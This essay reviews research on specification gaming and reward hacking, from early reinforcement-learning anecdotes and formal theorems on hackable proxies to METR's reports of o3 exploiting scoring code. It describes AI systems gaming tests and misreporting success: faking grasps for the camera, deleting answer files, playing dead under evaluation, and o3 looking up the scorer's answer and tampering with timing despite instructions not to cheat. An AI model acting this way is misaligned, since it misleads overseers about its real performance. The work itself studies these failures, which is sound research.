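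People often find it easier to judge a result than to specify it, so designers can also train a reward function on human judgments, as Clark and Amodei had suggested after the boat race. Within a year, a robot hand trained this way by Christiano and colleagues (2017) gamed its reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The system inferred a reward function from these choices and trained the hand to maximise it. All the clips were shot from the same angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

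People chose clips in which the hand covered the object because those clips looked successful, and training made that position more common. This could happen without the system knowing that anyone was watching. Dharna and colleagues quote the team as saying that adding visual cues to help people judge depth solved this particular problem.

Some systems exploit bugs in a simulator. In one case, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues consider such cases relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the designers' mistake was a false assumption about how the simulated world worked. Similarly, the designers of a real traffic-control system might assume, probably without ever thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security flaws, and a clever enough agent could find one.

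They come closest to discussing superintelligence in a sentence about "a very advanced AI system" that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. They offer this as an extreme example and don't say what the system would do next, whereas Bostrom argued that it would keep adding equipment to protect its reward signal.

Their definition contains only one of Bostrom's five claims, the clash between goal and intent. Their account of the causes adds the claim about foresight, since many of the false assumptions concern details the designers never thought of. They also keep a mild version of the claim that good early conduct gives no warning. In their version, a designer who has seen a mediocre algorithm behave well can't infer that a better one will. This resembles the form of Bostrom's treacherous turn that involves no pretence. They don't discuss whether a system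 might know what its designers meant, and they don't predict a catastrophe, though they expect specification problems to get harder as systems become more capable.

### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna also used the list to separate gaming from tampering, which the 2016 definition had combined. Around the end of 2019, she said that an agent games its reward when the designers chose the wrong reward function, and tampers with its reward when the function is badly implemented or is part of the environment that the agent can affect. The boat race is gaming because the scoring system worked exactly as written. Her example of tampering is an agent that triggered a bug in the arcade game Q*bert, after which the platforms started to blink and the agent quickly gained almost a million points.

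In their essay a few months later, Krakovna and colleagues drew the distinction differently. They treated bugs as cases of false assumptions and used "reward tampering" for agents that change the objective itself, whether it is stored in computer code or in people's preferences. For example, a traffic system could earn a high reward by giving users good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes their preferences. By this standard the Q*bert agent wasn't tampering, because as far as anyone could tell it scored its points by playing the buggy game and never altered the code that counted them.

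The later distinction seems more useful because it groups bugs with badly chosen rewards, both of which engineers can correct once they know about them, and separates out agents that could undo the correction. But the essay still counts tampering as a kind of specification gaming, so the broader name doesn't show which problem a system has.

When the list reached 50 cases, Krakovna knew of no real agent that had gained control of its reward channel, which she thought was probably because the agents of the day had too few actions available. A program-repair system on her list comes close. Researchers scored it by comparing the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers, and it found a version that deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no errors. Decades earlier, the program Eurisko had done something similar by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible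 for good results. Both had write access to something that determined their score, which fits Krakovna's explanation.

### Can designers just close the loophole?

Krakovna found that people who hear about a single case often reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. She used the list to answer this objection. Each loophole looks obvious afterwards, but it is hard to believe that a careful designer would have foreseen all 50.

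The cases are good evidence against overconfidence about designers' foresight. They are weaker evidence that repairs fail, because they come from many separate projects, and each designer might have closed one loophole and had no more trouble. Showing that repairs fail would require cases where a system found another loophole in the same task after its designers had closed the first.

In one example on the list, a researcher studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the researcher's system measured the new organism's speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. The researcher then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. In response, the organisms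 evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them always passed the test. They were far too simple to deceive anyone on purpose, but their behaviour in the test was still not evidence of how they would behave outside it.

Dharna and colleagues report another example. In a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units have shields that grow back. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The reward had the same flaw as in the bicycle example, because the agents gained reward when a shield went down and lost nothing when it came back up. After the researchers patched the exploit, the agents broke the simulator.

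But sometimes a repair is enough. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that played *Pokémon Red* and got reward for seeing screens unlike any it had seen before, which its programmer hoped would make it explore. Instead, it stayed in the starting town watching the moving water and flowers, because the animation kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new got the agent to explore the rest of the map. The depth cues in the grasping experiment seem to have worked too. So designers can sometimes close a loophole, but they can't tell in advance whether there is another one.

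*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, provides better evidence for much of this material. Lehman and Krakovna are among its six authors, and it is a sequel to the 2018 collection of evolutionary stories, covering machine learning more widely. It has 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers, though some of the anecdotes, such as the one about AlphaGo's move, describe successes. For 16 of the 26, the scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts. The others come from papers, interviews and blog posts, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes contacted the researchers for more details. The paper concentrates on surprises that people came across while working on something else, and mostly leaves out tests designed to see whether a system would misbehave.

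The accounts include questions the researchers couldn't answer. In one robotics experiment, a program that was supposed to set equally hard tasks for two agents began to push much harder against one of them, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. The collection also has small errors. For example, Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but it was a browser game that OpenAI ran through Universe, its software for training agents.

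Checking the stories makes each of them more credible but doesn't show how often such things happen. A list of 60 cases doesn't include the total number of agents trained in the same period, and 60 cases would be 1% of 6,000 agents but only 0.01% of 600,000. The list may make the problem look more common than it is, because people submit striking cases and leave out agents that learned the task properly. It may also make the problem look rarer, because many cases never reach a list, as the 16 newly documented ones suggest. Nobody knows which bias is larger. *AI Finds A Way* comes closest to giving a rate when it describes a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of making progress towards the game's goal.

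Readers of the list may also get the wrong impression of which cases matter. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, used the boat race to introduce specification gaming to policymakers, but added that engineers usually catch such obvious failures well before anyone uses the system. They worried more about errors that emerge slowly. Amazon, for example, trained a tool on the CVs of its past hires to rate job applicants from one to five stars. After several months, engineers found that it was marking down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". A collection of funny videos is unlikely to include many cases like this, because the tool's output looks like an ordinary rating.

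To estimate how often models game their tasks, researchers have to decide what to count before they look. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for language models in eight test settings. In one, a model acts as a customer-service agent and is told to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for angry customers and for friendly ones. If it did so in 40% of the angry conversations and 10% of the friendly ones, its rate of gaming would be 30%. Subtracting the friendly rate accounts for cases where the model left out the link by mistake, which can't be done with a single anecdote. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. But the researchers had put an opportunity to cheat into every setting, so their figures are rates for tasks that have a loophole and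 don't measure how many ordinary tasks have one.

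## Do the formal definitions support Bostrom's claim?

A list of cases can show that systems exploited particular objectives, but not whether some other imperfect objective would have been safe. To answer that, researchers needed a definition of reward hacking precise enough to prove theorems with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offered what they describe as the first such definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They also use Bostrom's phrase in passing, without assuming superintelligence, for the "perverse instantiations" that tend to follow when people optimise a proxy.

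Their definition compares two reward functions. The true reward measures what people want, and the proxy is what the system optimises. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$

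In other words, some change of behaviour would look like an improvement but make things worse. The definition assumes that a reward function can express what people want, which some critics dispute.

### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose one designer rewards the robot only for the attic, and another rewards it for the attic and the bedroom. Three of the robot's possible policies then score as follows:

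| Policy | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. No switch between these policies raises the second proxy while lowering the true reward. The same is true for all eight combinations of rooms, so the designer seems to have done no harm by forgetting the kitchen.

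But suppose the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic only if it lands heads. The second proxy is then hackable, because switching from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this generally happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A constant reward gives the system nothing to optimize, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is equivalent to the true reward for choosing between policies.

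This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities can trade a little of one thing for a little of another. For instance, the robot could clean the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often, which raises the second proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. Unless the two functions rank every such trade the same way, some trade raises the proxy but not the true reward. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness doesn't help, because they still leave room for small adjustments.

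Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as those of a machine that can only run one of five fixed programmes. Their proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into its opposite. At some point a preference between two policies has to reverse, and just before that it becomes a tie. The reward function at that point ranks the two policies equally but doesn't reverse any of the true reward's preferences.

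*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a gap in this proof. If the machine's only choice is whether to clean one room 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, a reward function can only favour more cleaning, favour less cleaning or rank all three policies equally. The first tie then makes all three equal, so the proxy is useless. The corrected theorem excludes such cases but is otherwise unchanged. Even for finite sets, the theorem offers designers little reassurance, because it doesn't show whether their particular proxy is safe. A neural network that outputs probabilities also resembles the coin-tossing robot more than the machine with five programmes.

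### How alarming is a hackable proxy?

The test for hackability is strict. A proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find them. This includes cases where the proxy ranks a very good policy too low. Skalse and colleagues say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward fails to favour doing so. They call hackability "far from a guarantee" of hacking, and they advise using a learned reward function to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

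One improvement is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of how the world works. Such a model, too, almost always ranks some pair of policies backwards. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model puts at most a fraction δ of the probability in the wrong place, then no reversal can be larger than ε as long as the agent plans no further ahead than about

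$H = \dfrac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$

steps. If the designer can tolerate reversals of up to 1 and the model is wrong by at most 1%, the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it to 101. So a model a hundred times more accurate supports plans only about nine times as long, and an agent that plans further ahead may do worse with the same flaw.

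### What happens to things the objective omits

Unlike the hackability theorem, which concerns what could go wrong, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about where optimisation leads. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

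Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and limits on attention and screen space mean that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so suppose the proxy counts only revenue and quality. With starting values of my own choosing replaced by round ones, and no attribute able to fall below zero, optimisation might go like this:

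| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first because the system had neglected revenue and quality. Once the true utility peaks, every further increase in the proxy lowers it. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.14 and lowers the true utility by nearly 1.9.

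Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimization of the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. Under further conditions, the true utility eventually falls below any given level. Of these theorems, this result comes closest to infrastructure profusion, where Bostrom's AI uses people as raw material.

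The result depends on the assumption that every attribute competes with the others for resources. Attributes do compete for screen space, but some valuable attributes support each other. If varied content stops people from getting bored and leaving, a system that maximises revenue would tend to keep it varied.

The theorem also requires trade-offs to get worse as the robot pushes them further, which seems realistic, since most things are worth less the more of them you already have. For the harm to be unlimited, at least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall extremely low. In the table the floor is zero, so the damage stops at 14.1, which is worse than the start but not disastrous.

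The least realistic assumption is that the robot optimises to the limit while nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that people revise objectives constantly, and show that this can help. If the robot moves slowly and never wastes resources, its owner can keep making gains by regularly updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. A robot that holds every omitted attribute constant, like one with a perfect impact penalty, also avoids the problem, and combining the two methods gives the best possible outcome. But the owner must remain able to change the objective. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would prevent this, so the favourable result assumes that the part of his claim that is hardest to test is false.

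### Two experiments from 2022

Two experiments, each with one of the 2016 authors on the team, measured the effects of stronger optimisation. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the first, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The team built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on the true reward. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, such as commuting time and acceleration in a traffic task. Others used the wrong measure for the right concept, or covered only part of what mattered.

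The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the agents' capacity increased. An invented traffic example shows why the change can be abrupt. Suppose ten cars are on a motorway and an eleventh is waiting to join. All eleven will travel at 80 km/h if it merges clumsily and at 85 if it merges well. A controller that maximises average speed and learns to merge the car well helps everyone. A more capable controller might learn to hold the eleventh car at the junction for ever. The other ten then travel at 100, so the average across all eleven is 1,000/11, or about 91. The proxy, average speed, has risen again, but the eleventh driver is stranded.

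Anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress, which supports a mild form of Bostrom's claim that good early conduct gives no warning. But the researchers chose the nine proxies because they were faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary objectives fail. Outside computer science, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the result when comparing AI agents with human ones, such as company directors, whose incentives differ from those of the people they act for.

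In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models whose reward comes from another model trained to predict people's preferences. They replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true reward exactly. They then trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the gold model's judgments and optimised a language model against them. In one set of runs, the language model had 1.2 billion parameters and the data set had 90,000 entries.

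They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the language model behaves as it did at the start and grows as its answers drift away. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, their curve for the gold reward under reinforcement learning is

$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln *d*, is zero. With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, that happens at ln *d* = 2, or *d* ≈ 7.4, and the gold reward there is about 2.2. By *d* ≈ 20 the curve is back at zero, so the language model is no better than before training. The proxy score keeps rising the whole time, roughly in proportion to *d*.

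Unlike the sudden drops in the other experiment, this decline is smooth. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, so over-optimisation need not come as a surprise. But their prediction depended on having a gold model to measure against, and developers have no equivalent for what people really want.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Later work confirms the general shape of the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, they found that the same formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization still occurred without the separate reward model, and it persisted after they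 corrected for length, a simple feature that the smaller models relied on more heavily.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat training as choosing the best of many answers whose quality varies like a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If *K* is the permitted divergence and *M* the number of comparisons in the data, the average gain is at most

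$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$

where *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term explains why the reward initially rises with the square root of the divergence. The second means that data eventually limits the gain, however hard the developer optimises. And because of the logarithm, more data helps slowly. If the ceiling follows √(ln *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

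Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, ln *M* for 99.0%, and a straight line for 57.1%. When that proxy was trained on noisy labels, ln *M* fit slightly better than √(ln *M*), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Their theorem limits only the gain. It doesn't prove that the true reward must fall once the data runs out, although it did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

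### The right reward and the wrong goal

All this work compares a proxy with the true reward and assumes that the system pursues the proxy. But a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin and loses a point for binning anything else. In its training offices, everything on the floor happens to be rubbish. The goals "bin the rubbish" and "bin whatever is on the floor" then earn the same reward, so the robot could learn either one. In a new office, a robot that has learned the second goal will competently throw away a dropped phone.

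Nothing here is hackable under the formal definition, because the robot was trained on the true reward. That reward would have penalised the robot for throwing the phone away, but this situation never came up in training. A better-written objective therefore wouldn't help, but training the robot in offices with phones on the floor might.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain why such failures are hard to rule out. Developers want a system that does well in every situation it will meet, but they can train it only on a sample. Many rules fit the sample equally well, and only a few are right everywhere. In their example, an image classifier learned to associate insects with leaves and then failed on insects against unusual backgrounds. Limits on model size and training time add further errors. They conclude that training almost never produces a system that fully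 satisfies its objective, even when the objective is right.

This complicates Bostrom's argument, which assumes that the machine has the final goal its programmers gave it. If training can instil a different goal, the programmers may not even get what they literally asked for. That doesn't make the machine safer, but its failure is no longer perverse instantiation, because it doesn't satisfy the stated goal.

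### From a low score to a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to proving the alarming part of Bostrom's claim. They consider a capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They start from the idea that incompetent agents are fairly safe. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

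They call performance catastrophic when the expected true reward falls below a threshold *v*, which lies between these two cases. To stay above it, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

$\dfrac{1}{p}\left[\, v \log_2 \dfrac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2 \dfrac{1-v}{1-b} \,\right]$

Here *b* is a baseline close to what an agent achieves by maximising an uninformed objective, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. If *p* is small, the designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes, because the agent will be unable to bring about most of them.

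With *v* = 0.5, *b* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which no developer would find prohibitive, so the alarming conclusion depends on much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues argue that such numbers are realistic, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

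The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but the value of one cluster still reveals nothing about the value of another. People's preferences are surely more orderly. Someone who objects to blackouts in Paris probably objects to them in Lyon. How much this regularity reduces the required information is probably the main question about the result, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of it to future work.

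They also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can be useful if the designers limit how hard the agent optimises it. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' curve, where moderate optimisation helps and too much destroys the gain.

### Which of the five claims does this support?

The mathematics best supports the first claim, that a machine can meet its goal in a way that goes against the intent of the people who set it. The hackability theorem shows that nearly every imperfect proxy makes this possible, and the results on omitted attributes and information show when strong optimisation will cause it. The second claim, about foresight, has only indirect support. None of the models includes what designers expect, but the information bound suggests why fixing loopholes one at a time might never be enough.

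The proofs don't address whether the machine knows what its makers meant. They assume, as Bostrom did, that the agent pursues its stated goal whatever it knows about the true one, so they can't show whether a real system that understands people will keep ignoring what they meant.

The experiments show that good results under weak optimisation can mislead, but no agent in them pretends to be safe. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to connect such misleading results with pretending to be safe. They prove from five axioms that an optimised agent puts too little effort into anything its evaluators don't check. They also conjecture that, above some capability threshold, the agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself. They present this as a formal version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, but their analysis of the threshold is only partial.

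The last claim, that the result is catastrophic and nobody can correct it, remains unproved. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the catastrophic potential of slightly wrong rewards had "yet to be rigorously established". Marklund and colleagues have since proved a version of it, but they define catastrophe as a low expected score, which doesn't rule out switching the agent off and trying again. Maier and colleagues argue for irreversible loss of control, but they add the premise that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and resist restrictions whatever their objective. That premise doesn't follow from the gap between proxy and intent.

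## Have language models ended the original worry or revived it?

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, mostly written by people, and then to follow instructions. It can usually interpret a request the way the person meant it. If you ask one to "make us smile", it will offer a joke, and it can explain why nobody wants their face paralysed. Bostrom's programmer couldn't rely on this ability, because he had to define his goal in code. Since late 2024, however, researchers have repeatedly caught language models cheating on their tasks, sometimes when the models could correctly predict that the user wouldn't approve. These cases challenge the view, which many people hold because language models interpret requests so well, that machines that take instructions too literally are obsolete.

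### An objective you can question

Matthew Barnett makes the most careful version of the objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that MIRI's researchers described two hard problems: writing down an objective that matches what people value, and getting an AI to pursue it. He doesn't accuse them of predicting that AIs would never understand people. He thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had gone a long way towards solving the problem of writing down the objective, and that MIRI should therefore expect less trouble than before.

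You can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and Barnett judged its answers to be approaching those of an average person. This makes it more useful to its makers than an AI that understood human values but might lie about them or say nothing. A designer could, in principle, use GPT-4's answers as the objective function. If plans to "make us smile" were scored by asking GPT-4 whether people would be glad of the result, paralysis would score badly even though nobody had forbidden it.

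Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. His first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at a task like that.

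The usual reply is that the genie knows but doesn't care, a phrase from an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. Bostrom's superintelligence also understood what its programmers meant, but this didn't change its goal. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda that cites Bostrom on this point and compares the machine to people who use contraception. They can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and feel no need to change their plans.

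Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may not care about human values. But he reads Bensinger's essay as a warning about a machine that cares too much about its objective, and a better objective would partly solve that problem. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's examples too.

The order of events also favours Barnett. Bostrom warned designers not to wait for an AI that could easily grasp their intentions, because by then it would resist any change to its goal. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. GPT-4 understood ordinary requests while its developers could still retrain it, so they had an opportunity that Bostrom didn't expect them to have.

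It is less clear that GPT-4's judgements would stay reliable if they were used as an objective. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. But training subjects a reward function to millions of attempts to find a case it gets wrong, which a human judge rarely faces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already shown in 2022 that a model trained to judge answers becomes unreliable once another model is optimised hard against it.

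### Imitation and reward

Steven Byrnes expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, but he agrees with much of the objection when it is applied to the language models of a few years ago. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes their good behaviour to how they learn. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns what people tend to write in a given situation, and afterwards it writes the same sort of thing. If someone asks for help making paperclips, it gives the kind of advice people ordinarily give instead of searching for the plan that would produce the most paperclips.

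He illustrates how much comes from imitation with some guesses about a model's chance of writing a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each doubles the chance of success. Pretraining multiplies it by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 doublings. Feedback adds 3.3 doublings and reinforcement learning 4.9, so imitation in pretraining accounts for 95% of the total. Byrnes's rough figure is 99%. He adds that this share could change if developers do much more reinforcement learning, and that people should then worry more.

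Byrnes's reason is that the later training stages select for different things. He says a pretrained model has some tendency to be nice, some to be nice until it has a chance to betray somebody, and some to be grumpy or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes the grumpiness. It can't separate real niceness from the temporary kind, since both look the same to a rater, but real niceness stays more common in the model because it is much more common in human writing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by any means. Byrnes expects this to favour lying and cheating, and he cites complaints from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models do more of both.

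He worries more about a future kind of AI that would learn from reward, as he thinks brains do, without copying human behaviour at all. Its desires would come from a reward function that somebody had to write in code, and a careless line would matter as much as Bostrom said. Nobody has built such an AI, so this part of the argument is a forecast. His claim about reinforcement learning in language models is easier to test.

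### Can the reward be written in English?

Developers no longer have to write every reward in code. They can list principles in plain English and have a language model judge whether an answer follows them, which is roughly how Anthropic's "constitutional AI" works. The model interprets "don't do anything the user would object to" much as a person would, which seems to remove the original worry that a machine would satisfy the literal wording of an instruction but not its intent.

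Byrnes replies that reward models trained on people's preferences work because developers optimise against them gently, usually by penalising the language model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour. Under stronger optimisation, the language model finds bad answers that score highly, such as one word repeated over and over. This is harmless in a language model, which becomes less capable as it drifts. But an AI that had to learn everything from reward would need the stronger optimisation to become competent at all.

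He also points out that a judge can only punish what it detects, so a model may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave. Suppose that cheating raises the score by *g*, that the judge detects it with probability *p*, and that detection costs *c*. Cheating then changes the expected reward by

$g - pc$

which is positive whenever *p* is below *g*/*c*. If a successful cheat is worth 1 point and getting caught costs 10, cheating pays wherever the chance of detection is under 10%. Better English can make it clearer to the judge what counts as cheating, but it doesn't help the judge see what happened.

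Models used as judges can also reward irrelevant features. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for MIRI, describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model also happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. The habit was harmless, but it spread to later models because OpenAI used some of those answers to train them.

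Natural language makes it much easier to say what you want, but checking whether you got it is still difficult. For programming and mathematics, developers also rely heavily on automatic tests, which are cheap to run and can't be swayed by a persuasive answer. These tests are proxies for what developers want, like those used in earlier systems, and much of the recent cheating involves them.

### Asking o3 not to cheat

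METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that the latest models were trying to get impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting the scoring code. It had the most examples from o3, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. The program it wrote looked up the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

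METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes a small experiment on whether o3 would stop if asked. The task was to speed up a script for training language models. METR ran it 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with each of four additions, and counted how often o3's first output contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints the results, which work out as follows:

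| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Alzheimer's researchers will use the script, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The seemingly perverse rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs. If the added sentence had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The 80% is also uncertain, since 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The experiment can't show which wording works best, though none of them came close to working.

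The task was also far from typical. Across a broad set of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs. On a separate set of research-engineering tasks the rate was more than 43 times as high, which puts it above 30%. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. (These overall figures are for an earlier version of o3, and METR thinks it probably missed some cases.)

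METR then tested whether o3 could recognize what it was doing. After o3 had planned to look up the scorer's answer, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR contrasts this with the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race and so couldn't have recognized that it was doing anything wrong.

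Questioning o3 afterwards may prompt a confession, but that doesn't prove it was considering the user's wishes when it made the plan. METR also considers that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional tricks are allowed. That explanation fits the original instructions better than the version that said not to cheat. METR had also paid people to do the same tasks, with bonuses for high scores, and knew of only one case in which they had cheated this way, although they also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

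A machine that took instructions literally, as Bostrom's does, would have obeyed "please do not cheat", then perhaps found something awful that didn't count as cheating. o3 violated both the wording and the spirit of the instruction. Its conduct fits Bostrom's description only if its goal came from training, where high scores on automatic tests earned reward, rather than from the user's message. METR notes that o3 received no reward in these evaluations, so it had presumably learned the habit of cheating in training. That habit of chasing scores is closer to Bostrom's example of the machine that seizes its reward signal than to the one that paralyses faces.

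### Who does the model try to please?

If cheating comes from reinforcement learning, models should cheat more after it than before. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this on four pairs of publicly available models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by other models trained this way. On average across the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming settings and by 301% in programming settings, which resemble much of the training.

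These are relative increases, and they may partly reflect the later models' greater ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, so they had no chance to cheat there. The pattern still matches what Byrnes predicted.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success than METR with simple instructions. When they told models not to use the specific exploit being tested, gaming fell to almost nothing in a test where the model could log invalid sales to meet a quota, but it fell much less in programming tests. They point out that in real use nobody would know in advance which exploit to forbid.

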